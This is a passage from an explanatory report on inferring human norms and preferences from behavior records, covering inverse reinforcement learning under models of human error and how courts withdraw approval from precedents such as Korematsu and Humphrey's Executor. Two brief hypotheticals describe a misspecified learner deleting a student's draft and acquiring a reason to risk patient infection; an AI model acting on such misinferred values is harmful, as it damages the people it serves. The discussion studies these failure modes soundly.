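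False beliefs matter because people act on what they think will happen. A nurse who wrongly thinks that gloves make hand-washing unnecessary may skip washing despite caring about infection as much as anyone. A learner that assumes the nurse's beliefs are accurate would infer that the nurse cares little about patients.

For inconsistency over time, Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, a standard model in psychology of how people undervalue the future. It multiplies the value of an outcome that is d steps away by

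1 / (1 + kd),

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Take k = 1 with steps of a day. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, the person compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they compare 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44 and choose to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, which most IRL research assumes, multiplies value by the same factor for every extra day, so it never produces such a reversal.

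People differ in whether they anticipate the reversal. A "naive" person plans as if their future self will have the same preferences they have now. A "sophisticated" person correctly predicts that they will give in to temptation and plans around it.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people looking for lunch on a simple map with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. One doughnut shop is near the starting point, and the other is right beside the shortest route to the café. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the café by the shortest route but goes into the doughnut shop beside it. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, avoids that shop by taking a longer route to the café.

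An example with invented numbers shows how the formula produces both routes. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 points on arrival and −9 one step later, when regret sets in, while the café is worth 10 points one step after arrival. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 points in total and a doughnut is worth 1. Suppose also that k is 1 and that the first doughnut shop is two steps from the start, the second three and the café five.

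At the start, the café is worth 10/7 = 1.43 to Alice, the nearer doughnut shop 10/3 − 9/4 = 1.08, and the second one 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.70, so she heads for the café. But at the second shop's door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 9/2 = 5.5 and the café, two steps further on, only 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Beth foresees this. A detour that reaches the café in seven steps is worth 10/9 = 1.11 to her, which still narrowly beats the nearer doughnut shop.

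A learner that allows only for random error would take Alice's choice of a doughnut as evidence that she prefers doughnuts. It would then have to treat her walk past the nearer doughnut shop as noise, since someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have stopped there.

### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues did not tell their learner which error a person was making. It had to work out preferences, beliefs and biases at the same time, which it did by Bayesian inference:

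1. Describe a possible person by what they value, what they believe about which restaurants are open, whether they discount hyperbolically and if so whether they are naive or sophisticated, how steeply they discount, and how noisy their choices are.
2. Give every such person a prior probability. Evans and colleagues spread it evenly over a bounded range.
3. Calculate how likely each possible person would be to walk the observed route.
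4. Multiply the two and rescale, so that P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person).

From Alice's route, the learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. For Beth's route, the best explanations balance the café's appeal against the strength of her discounting. She would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop if she cared little for the café, and could have safely walked past the doughnuts if she cared enormously about it.

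Beth's detour could also be due to a false belief. The map has a noodle shop, and if it is closed, she may have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was shut, and settled for the café. For the learner, this explanation requires both a strong belief that the shop is open and a strong liking for noodles. If she did not believe it was open, her route is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

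The same method, applied to the hospital log, would spread its probability across the rows of the forgetting table. Every row fits the log, so the result would depend almost entirely on the prior. Routes are more informative than a washing rate because different errors change a route in different ways.

Evans and colleagues checked the learner's conclusions against people's. In the first of three experiments, 120 participants had already seen the walker choose the café twice and knew that the walker was well informed. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice yielded to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The learner and the participants agreed on the three leading types of explanation for each route. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences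 above temptation, an explanation that works only for a narrow range of tastes.

The third experiment is the most relevant to learning from records. Fifty participants saw one person make three trips, eating doughnuts twice and taking Beth's detour to the café once. The learner assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, and 54% of participants (±7 points) judged that the person preferred it. Counting visits would have suggested a preference for doughnuts.

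With that margin of error, the participants may have been evenly split. That is still far from the result we would expect if people simply took the most frequent choice as the preferred one. But agreement with human judges does not show that the learner was right, because the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

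Treating the undiscounted values as the real ones is also a normative assumption. It favors what Alice wanted when she set out for the café over what she wanted at the doughnut shop's door. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but Alice's route does not show which preference should count. The same question arises for Bernheim and Rangel's diner, who planned to skip dessert and then ordered it.

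Economists give a more general reason why beliefs are hard to separate from preferences, which is that observed behavior provides too little information to determine both. By Rawat and Rust's count, a hospital with two situations ("busy" and "quiet") and two actions (washing or not washing) has 11 unknown numbers, covering what staff value, what they expect to happen and how much they discount the future. Observing their behavior gives only two numbers, the washing rate in each situation.

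The usual way to close the gap is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This is convenient because one can estimate the real probabilities from data, but it rules out false beliefs without evidence. Under this assumption, the nurse who trusts gloves would appear indifferent to infection.

One can also treat the reward as known and infer people's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. Given that assumption, Anderson and colleagues could use the direction of the players' serves to infer what they believed about their chances. This works for tennis because nobody seriously disputes what the players want, whereas what people want is usually in dispute when the goal is to learn a norm.

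### Learning the error model from data

Handwritten models of human error can do harm when they are wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and loses sleep at the end but still misses the deadline. The student's mistake is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. A learner that instead attributes the behavior to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

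Nobody has a full list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without some restriction, so Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two ways of ruling out the absurd planners that remained.

The first method requires tasks already labeled with what the person wanted. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on these tasks to turn a map and a reward function into the person's behavior. They then froze the network and, for each new task, adjusted the reward function until the network's output matched what the person did. The other method needs no labels, but it assumes that people are close to optimal and biases the learned planner toward optimal planning.

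"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tested two ways of learning how people plan, using simulated people who walked around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were naive or sophisticated discounters, some were too confident or not confident enough that their steps would go as planned, and some saw only nearby rewards. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracy hurt the estimates more than learning the biases helped, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of people did better.

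Better networks than those of 2019 could change that comparison, but the need for labels is more lasting. At the hospital, a designer would need cases in which the staff's wishes were known independently of the log, such as a training exercise with a prize for washing every time. Their lapses in the exercise would show how they forget, and the learner could correct for similar lapses in the log. This assumes that people forget in the same way on an ordinary shift as when a prize is at stake, but Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

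### What a wrong error model costs

Since every model of human error is wrong to some degree, it matters how much damage a given mistake can do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the question as follows. A person with true reward function R* behaves according to some process g, so a learner observes the policy g(R*). The learner assumes a different process, f, and settles on a reward function R_h that would produce the same policy under f:

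f(R_h) = g(R*).

The mismatch between f and g is misspecification. Roughly, f is robust to it if R_h is always equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also assume unlimited data, so any error comes from the model.

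The perfect optimality model, which assumes that people always take a best action, is not robust to any misspecification. For example, if a nurse washes their hands 999 times and skips once, a learner that assumes optimality has to conclude that skipping was just as good as washing.

Boltzmann rationality does better. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. By the weaker standard, it tolerates any process in which people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Staff who prefer to wash but forget 55% of the time don't meet this condition, because they wash at only 40% of contacts. If they forgot at 20% of contacts and preferred washing just as strongly, they would wash at 71%, and the Boltzmann model would correctly infer that they prefer washing.

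Inverse reinforcement learning is far more sensitive to errors in the discount rate and the transition dynamics than to errors in β. The discount rate sets how much people care about later rewards, and the transition dynamics describe how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. Skalse and Abate proved that nearly all natural models, including the standard ones, lose their guarantee if either is wrong. In 2023 they noted that their criteria required exact equivalence, and presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward function.

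In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced all-or-nothing standards of robustness with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward function is always within distance ε of the true one. They proved that if the assumed discount rate or dynamics differ from the real ones by any amount, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. They describe reward functions at that distance as nearly orthogonal, or close to unrelated. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle corresponds to a distance of about 0.71.

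An invented case shows how a tiny error in a model of human behavior can hide a real preference. Suppose a learner assumes people multiply value by 0.95 for each step of delay, when the true factor is 0.96. Now add to any reward function a bonus for washing of 1,000 points now and a penalty of 1,000/0.95, or about 1,053 points, one step later. At 0.95 the two cancel out, so the learner predicts the same behavior with or without them, and no amount of data can show it which version is right. At 0.96 the penalty outweighs the bonus by more than 10 points, which is enough to reverse a real preference for washing worth 5 points. Moving the assumed factor closer to 0.96 does not help, because a larger bonus and penalty can produce the same error.

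Errors in the assumed dynamics work the same way, with bets in place of loans. A reward function could add 9,900 points if a patient becomes infected and subtract 100 if not. If the chance of infection is 1%, as the learner assumes, the bet is worth zero points on average and does not affect behavior. If the true chance is 2%, the bet is worth 100 points on average, and a machine that had learned it would have a reason to take risks with infection.

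Skalse and Abate also considered learners that are slightly wrong about the person's policy, because the model is a little off or the sample is small. In this case, no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1. One reason is that people who are nearly indifferent can behave almost identically even when their preferences are opposite. With β at 1, someone who prefers washing by 0.001 points washes 50.025% of the time, and someone who prefers skipping by the same amount washes 49.975% of the time. A learner that confuses the two gets the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores how strongly people care, so it counts this as the worst possible error even though neither person would mind much.

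### How far the worst cases bear on practice

In these theorems, a learner "fails" when it is no longer guaranteed to be accurate. For each small mistake in the model, there is at least one true reward function for which the learner could infer a very different one. The theorems do not establish how often this happens with real people. The counterexamples above rely on huge bonuses that almost exactly cancel out, and few people have values like that. A learner that considered only simple reward functions would never infer such values.

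Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may remove the bad cases, provided that the restriction does not also exclude the true reward function. They suggest that a more probabilistic definition of robustness, or a less demanding distance, might yield milder results. Their theorems on the discount rate cover exponential discounting, and they leave open whether hyperbolic models such as the one Evans and colleagues used are just as sensitive.

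*Human irrationality* (2021) studies reward inference empirically, using many models of bias from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate's summary in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), wrong models of behavior can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. The worst-case theorems do not guarantee that the errors will shrink in this way.

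*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result about demonstrators who behave as a slightly different reward function would lead them to, such as people who are a little mistaken about the task. The reward function learned from such a person carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own mistaken one. A wrong β is harmless here too, since it only rescales the reward. But the result doesn't cover the forgetful hospital staff, because they behave like people who mildly prefer to skip washing, which is not a slight variation on strongly preferring to wash.

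IRL also works at scale when the aim is useful predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers' errors are probably small and varied, and drivers mostly want to arrive soon, so the most popular route is a decent guide to the best one. It is much harder to infer the norm from hand-washing records with 40% compliance, because most of the recorded behavior violates it.

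Better predictions of what people do don't necessarily bring better knowledge of what they want. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, dropped the usual assumption that people plan over the whole future. They trained several planners that shared one reward function but added up rewards over different numbers of steps, along with a component that mixed the planners according to the situation. They tested the system on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On held-out trips, accuracy in predicting people's actions rose from 54.9% to 64.7% for the road and from 62.9% to 71.8% for the highway.

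These are substantial gains on real human data, and the inferred planning depth correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. But the learned reward function was consistent with the one the standard method found. The richer model of error mostly improved the account of how people act, and gave little evidence that the simpler model had inferred their goals incorrectly.

### Errors that carry information

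A learner can infer more about a person's preferences from a systematic error than from flawless behavior, if it knows about the error. *Human irrationality* describes a walker who must choose whether to pass near a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational walker stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimistic walker ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one they prefer.

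Something similar holds for people who are still learning what to do. A new film viewer may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and a new nurse may take months to form good habits. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that IRL normally assumes a demonstrator whose behavior has settled. They studied what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner.

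A "no-regret" learner improves until its average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero. An observer of such a learner can work out which action is best, but in general nothing more. The proof uses a person who always takes the same action. They might value only that action or value all the actions equally, and their behavior would be the same either way.

The other kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula while its estimates of each action's value gradually become accurate. If an observer counts how often this learner takes each action and converts the counts into values, the observer's average error shrinks toward zero over time. This works because the learner keeps making mistakes, and it chooses bad options less often than mediocre ones. The observer must know β, and the learner's estimates must eventually become correct. A nurse who gets used to skipping hand-washing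 and never learns of the infections that follow would break the second condition.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a formula for error with an upper limit, declared for each demonstrator, on how far that person falls short of the best possible score. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can narrow this set but never widen it.

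In the main test, 20 simulated demonstrators crossed a grid that contained 20 shortcuts, and each knew only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the true best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, where 0 is perfect. A standard method that assumes errors are random barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the most common routes as the good ones. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained with the new method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average. With the standard method, the figure was 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

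The method succeeds in these tests because people make different mistakes, so some know what others don't. If everyone at the hospital forgets in the same way, observing more staff will not help. Suppose washing scores w and skipping scores 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. If we assume that staff who wash 40% of the time average at most 0.1 below the best possible score, w can be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.583, so washing could be better or worse than skipping. If the limit is 0.6 instead, w can take any value from 0 to 1.

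Adding a second group of staff who wash 95% of the time, with a limit of 0.05, would exclude almost every value of w that favors skipping and leave w at 0.47 or above. But if skipping were the better action, this group would fall far short of the best score. Setting the limit at 0.05 therefore assumes that people who nearly always wash are doing nearly the right thing. When nobody knows the limits, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial and error, which still requires a measure of success from outside the log.

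## How courts withdraw approval from a precedent

Court records, unlike hospital logs, include decisions that cancel earlier ones. When judges overrule a precedent, they announce on a known date that courts should stop following it, and they usually explain why. A learner can therefore see, without a model of human error, that the judges have withdrawn approval. However, overrulings are rare. Courts also abandon decisions less openly, and they sometimes keep following decisions they think are wrong.

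### How a decision binds

A court's written opinion usually contains more than later courts have to follow. The binding part is the holding, the court's answer to the legal question it had to settle to decide who won. Everything else is a side remark, or dictum (plural dicta). Suppose a court orders a hospital to compensate a patient because staff broke a written hygiene rule. If the judge adds that the patient would have won even without the rule, that remark is a dictum. According to Famous Trials' *Did the Roberts Court Overrule Korematsu in Trump v Hawaii (2018)?*, dicta can be a very strong guide to how a court might rule in future, but they are not essential to the holding, and later judges may depart from them.

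Lower courts must follow the holdings of the courts above them, whether or not they agree. A highest court has more freedom to depart from its own past decisions, but how much varies by country and period. The US Supreme Court first overruled one of its own decisions in 1810, according to Hennen's count for the Pew Research Center, *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026).

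Britain's highest court, then the House of Lords, took much longer to claim the power to overrule its own decisions. From 1898 its judges held that their past decisions bound them, so only Parliament could correct their mistakes. In the Practice Statement of 1966, they announced that they would normally follow those decisions but would depart from one when it appeared right to do so. They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. Lower courts still had to follow the House of Lords. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the judges used the power to overrule a decision on criminal attempts that they had made only the year before.

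A learner has to know whether a court could overrule a precedent before treating its failure to do so as approval. For example, a House of Lords decision that was still standing in 1960 is poor evidence that the judges of 1960 approved of it, because they believed they had no power to overrule it.

### Following a rule without defending it

Even judges who can overrule a decision may keep it for reasons other than its merits, as the Supreme Court did in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015). Stephen Kimble had patented a toy that shoots foam string from the palm of the hand, like Spider-Man's web. He settled a lawsuit with Marvel for about half a million dollars and 3% of future sales, with no end date. Neither side knew about *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), in which the Supreme Court had held that a patent holder cannot collect royalties for use of an invention after its patent expires.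 When Marvel discovered the case, it asked a court to let it stop paying once Kimble's patent expired in 2010.

The trial court agreed, and so did the appeals court. The appeals judges called the *Brulotte* rule counterintuitive and its rationale "arguably unconvincing", but they had to apply it. Another appeals court had explained in 2002 that it could not overrule a Supreme Court decision "no matter how dubious its reasoning strikes us".

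The Supreme Court could have overruled the precedent, but it kept the rule by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority, "Respecting *stare decisis* means sticking to some wrong decisions." She pointed out that the doctrine matters only when a decision is wrong, since a correct one needs no such support. The Court therefore requires a "special justification" to overrule a precedent, beyond the claim that it was a mistake.

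Kimble argued that *Brulotte* rested on bad economics, because royalties after a patent expires often help competition. The Supreme Court found no error in his economic analysis, which most scholars share. Kagan replied that *Brulotte* had not depended on the economic point, and that if it had, Congress should correct the mistake. Congress had repeatedly amended the patent laws without changing the rule. The rule was also easy to apply, and some businesses might have written contracts that relied on it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called the precedent baseless and damaging.

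All three courts applied the ban on these royalties, but the appeals court openly disliked it and the Supreme Court declined to say whether it was good policy. The majority did endorse the norm that courts should leave settled rules alone unless they have a strong reason to change them.

### Distinguishing, narrowing and disuse

Instead of overruling a precedent they dislike, judges can sometimes distinguish it, which means finding a relevant difference between the earlier case and the new one. For example, *Brulotte* bars royalties for a patent after it expires, but a judge could still order a company to keep paying if the payments are for a trade secret. Distinguishing leaves the precedent in force and is weak evidence that anyone disapproves of it.

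A later court narrows a precedent when it restates the rule so that it covers fewer cases. If the Supreme Court had held that *Brulotte* applies only to patent holders who dominate their market, the precedent would have nominally remained in force but would no longer have bound most of the people it used to.

A precedent can also fall into disrepute while still formally in force. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to report to a wartime relocation camp for people of Japanese ancestry. American University Washington College of Law's *The Supreme Court’s travel ban ruling* recounts that Congress passed acts in 1971 and 1988 to undo the decision, and that in 2011 the acting solicitor general, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, confessed error. But according to WRAL's *Notorious Court Ruling on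 Japanese Internment Is Finally Tossed Out*, the precedent remained law because no case gave the justices a good opportunity to overrule it.

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), five Supreme Court justices upheld President Trump's ban on travel by citizens of several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, compared their reasoning to *Korematsu*. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided" and "has been overruled in the court of history". He also wrote that *Korematsu* had nothing to do with the case, which makes his remark a dictum. Sotomayor still welcomed the remark as a formal repudiation of *Korematsu*, but she thought the majority had reused that decision's dangerous logic.

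Greene (2019), in *Is Korematsu Good Law?*, calls this overruling empty, mainly because courts overrule particular propositions and Roberts did not make clear which ones he was rejecting. Roberts condemned sending US citizens to concentration camps "solely and explicitly on the basis of race", which leaves open what he thought about noncitizens, curfews, or policies in which race is one ground among several. The overruling was also a dictum, but that matters less because in practice no lower court would revive a decision that a majority of the Supreme Court had called wrong.

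In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld a wartime curfew for people of Japanese ancestry. *Supreme Court Errors That Persist* asks what Roberts's remark means for that decision. Judges also cite *Korematsu* approvingly as an early statement that racial classifications call for especially strict review, and Greene presumes the Court did not mean to discard that part of the decision.

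Greene is persuasive about the legal scope of the remark, but the remark leaves little doubt that the justices condemned the camps. Legal status was a worse guide to approval before 2018, because a learner that relied on it would have treated *Korematsu* as approved law for decades after Congress had repudiated the decision.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule a much-used precedent. The case concerned whether Congress may stop the president from firing the heads of certain agencies. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had held that the president must be able to fire executive officers at will.

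Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the justices unanimously distinguished *Myers*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. The Court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members held no part of the executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

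In 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's*.

By then the Court had narrowed *Humphrey's* several times. In 2010 it refused to extend the precedent to officials with two layers of protection from removal, and in *Seila Law* (2020) to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single head. Ballotpedia also counts *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) as a narrowing, because the Court struck down a similar protection at a housing finance agency. None of these decisions removed the protection for commissions with several members. In *Seila Law*, Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by giving the bureau several heads.

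Roberts wrote the majority opinion in *Slaughter* too. The Supreme Court narrowed *Humphrey's* almost to nothing by reading it as protecting only agencies that exercise no executive power at all, then overruled whatever remained: "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." Roberts wrote that stare decisis is weakest in constitutional cases because Congress cannot correct the Court's mistakes by passing a law, as it could have done in *Kimble*. He then went through four factors, and Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered him on each.

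**Quality of reasoning.** Roberts argued that an agency that enforces laws against private parties exercises executive power, and that adding "quasi" to a label doesn't change this. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who in 1952 compared the word to a bedspread pulled over an unmade bed. Sotomayor replied that such labels had a long history before 1935. She also argued that the Constitution mentions no general removal power, and that Congress and presidents had accepted commissions like the FTC since 1887.

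**Consistency with other cases.** In Roberts's account, the Court had been retreating from *Humphrey's* for decades and had applied it only once, in 1958, to a commission that settled war claims. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the justices acknowledged that the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive. Sotomayor cited *Morrison* as an extension of *Humphrey's* because it upheld job protection for an independent prosecutor.

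The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* supports part of each story. It reports that courts at first applied *Humphrey's* broadly and that more recent cases narrowed it.

**Workability.** Roberts argued that nobody knew how to apply the precedent. Lower-court judges disagreed about whether it protected all commissions with several members, only those balanced between parties, or only those closely resembling the FTC of 1935. Sotomayor, dissenting, blamed the confusion on the Supreme Court, which had recently departed from *Humphrey's* in emergency orders. Of the four lower-court opinions Roberts cited for these readings, three date from 2025 and one from 2024. The dates support Sotomayor's claim that the confusion was new, but the emergency orders may not have caused it, since the firings of 2025 also brought a wave of lawsuits.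 She added that the new rule would be harder to apply because the majority had left room for a Federal Reserve exception without defining its limits.

Congress had plainly relied on *Humphrey's*. Within weeks of the decision in 1935, the House of Representatives amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to include the same protection from removal. Roberts answered that this reliance was not legitimate, because Congress had used the precedent to take power that belonged to the president. Sotomayor objected that this gets stare decisis backwards, and her argument is stronger. If people may rely only on correct precedents, reliance can never be a reason to keep a wrong one, yet the Court had explained in *Kimble* that stare decisis matters only when a precedent is wrong.

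*A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, criticizes the majority for giving stare decisis little or no weight. Roberts discussed every stare decisis factor, but the factors provided less of a check than their number suggests, because his answers on quality and reliance both depended on his view that *Humphrey's* was wrong, and his answer on consistency depended on the Court's earlier narrowing of *Humphrey's*.

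### How often the Supreme Court overrules itself

Hennen used data from the Library of Congress and the Supreme Court Database to count the cases in which the Supreme Court overturned an earlier ruling.

| Terms | Cases decided | Cases that overturned an older ruling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1904 | 4,901 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 1905–1924 | 4,370 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 1925–1944 | 3,295 | 36 | 1.1% |
| 1945–1964 | 2,531 | 30 | 1.2% |
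| 1965–1984 | 3,269 | 69 | 2.1% |
| 1985–2004 | 2,209 | 44 | 2.0% |
| 2005–2024 | 1,471 | 21 | 1.4% |

The Court overturned older rulings in about one case a term in the latest period, down from three or four a term between 1965 and 1984. The share of cases that did so fell less steeply than the number, because the Court now decides fewer cases. *Slaughter* was decided too late to be included in these figures.

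These percentages divide overrulings by new decisions, not by the number of old decisions still in force, so they do not give the chance that a given precedent will be overruled. Still, a learner would gain little by relying on overrulings alone, because 1,450 of the 1,471 most recent cases contain none, and most of the precedents they cite presumably range from warmly approved to barely tolerated.

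The count also depends on what qualifies as an overruling. In *How the Supreme Court has quietly overturned precedent* (Rascoe, 2026), the legal scholar Adam Feldman says that the Court sometimes overturns a precedent without explicitly calling the earlier decision invalid. *Humphrey's* may be an example. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in 1988 that the Court had swept it "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles". If he was right, the precedent had lost its force 38 years before the justices said so. The *Slaughter* dissenters believed it was still in full force until 2026.

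A list limited to explicit overrulings will miss precedents that courts have overruled without saying so. To include them, someone has to decide when a precedent has been narrowed so much that it no longer stands, and the justices could not agree on whether that had happened to *Humphrey's*. Software and language models that detect overruled cases face the same difficulty.

### Horty's reason model

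The philosopher John Horty developed a formal model of precedent that makes the effects of an overruling easier to see. In this "reason model", a case has three parts:

- The factors, which are the facts that favor one side or the other.
- The outcome, which is the side that won.
- The reason, which is a set of factors favoring the winner that the court considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side.

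A decision implies a priority order. Let R be the winner's reason, and let V be any set of factors in the case that favored the loser. The court has ranked R above V, written V < R. The same ranking applies to any larger set of factors for the winning side that includes R, since adding support cannot weaken the winner's case. Combining the rankings from all past cases gives the order for the whole collection. The collection is inconsistent if it ranks one reason above another and also below it. A court that respects precedent may decide a new case either way, as long as its decision does not create such a conflict.

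In a hypothetical case, a tribunal decides whether to discipline nurses who skipped washing their hands. The factors that favor discipline are an open wound and an earlier warning, while short staffing favors the nurse.

| Case | Factors present | Outcome | Reason | Ranking it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1995) | Open wound; short staffing | No discipline | Short staffing | Open wound < short staffing |
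| B (2005) | Open wound, earlier warning; short staffing | Discipline | Earlier warning | Short staffing < earlier warning |
| C (2020) | Open wound; short staffing | Discipline | Open wound | Short staffing < open wound |

In case B, the tribunal distinguished case A. It reached a different result because the nurse in case B had ignored a warning, and the rankings from the two cases are consistent. Case C has exactly the same factors as case A but the opposite outcome, so the tribunal can reach that outcome only by overruling A. This replaces "open wound < short staffing" in the order with its reverse and leaves the ranking from case B unchanged.

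A learner that keeps all three cases has an inconsistent collection. If another nurse skips washing before treating an open wound on a short-staffed ward, case A requires the tribunal to let the nurse off and case C requires discipline. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two conflicting precedents support opposite outcomes in a third case. To avoid this problem, *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the hierarchy of courts and the order of cases in time to its model. The model can then treat a case as no longer binding if it was overruled or decided *per incuriam*, meaning that the judges overlooked a law or precedent they should have applied.

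Panels that merely followed case A before 2020 would have added nothing to the order, because it already contained the ranking. But after the overruling, deleting case A alone leaves their decisions, which imply the same rejected ranking. The learner has to remove the ranking wherever it occurs, which fits Greene's point that courts overrule propositions. Sotomayor raised the same issue in *Slaughter* when she asked whether the 1958 war-claims decision could survive, given that it rested on *Humphrey's*.

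The model also includes narrowing. Suppose the soap dispenser had also been empty in case A, but the tribunal gave only short staffing as its reason. In case C, the tribunal could then have reinterpreted A as depending on both short staffing and the empty dispenser. Short staffing alone would no longer outrank an open wound, so the tribunal could discipline the nurse in C without overruling anything.

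Horty's "result model" takes this caution to its limit by treating every factor that favored the winner as part of the reason, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains. A precedent then controls a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side. Suppose a nurse who had received a warning skips washing on a short-staffed ward, but the patient has no open wound. Case B requires discipline under the reason model, because the tribunal said the warning was enough, but not under the result model, because case B also involved a wound. How much a learner can infer from a decision therefore depends on how far it trusts the court's stated reasons.

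For both models, someone has to list the factors and decide which side each one favors. The models represent what the law requires, which may differ from what the judges would prefer. A panel that followed case A reluctantly would produce the same ranking as one that agreed with it.

### What an overruling tells a learner

An overruling is strong evidence about whether a body with authority approves of a precedent, which is one meaning of endorsement. It is weaker evidence of what other people approve of, or of what the judges themselves would think on reflection. Overruling also requires a body with the power to withdraw approval, which is one reason people have to look for other signs in customary international law, such as protests by states.

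The date of an overruling shows when a precedent's legal status changed, but opinion may have changed much earlier. The Supreme Court decided *Korematsu* in 1944, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote in 2018 that it had been wrong from the start. A learner that dated the moral judgment to 2018 would be wrong by decades.

A precedent's status may also change because the Court's majority has changed. All nine justices supported *Humphrey's* in 1935, and six rejected it in 2026. The three dissenters in *Kimble*, who wanted to overrule a precedent, all joined the majority in *Slaughter*. The two members of the *Kimble* majority who were still on the Court, Kagan and Sotomayor, dissented. This pattern suggests that a precedent's weight depends partly on who the judges are, and a later majority could reverse *Slaughter* too. Two cases are weak evidence, though, especially since one involved a statute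 and the other the Constitution.

Finally, a court may overrule a precedent for reasons that have little to do with whether conduct was right. The justices in *Slaughter* disagreed about who should control federal agencies, and a court may also drop a rule because judges find it hard to apply. More than half of the overrulings in Hennen's count concerned economic activity or criminal procedure. A system that learned to treat overruling as a sign of immorality would group a commissioner's protection from being fired with the wartime camps.

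## How well machines read the status of a precedent

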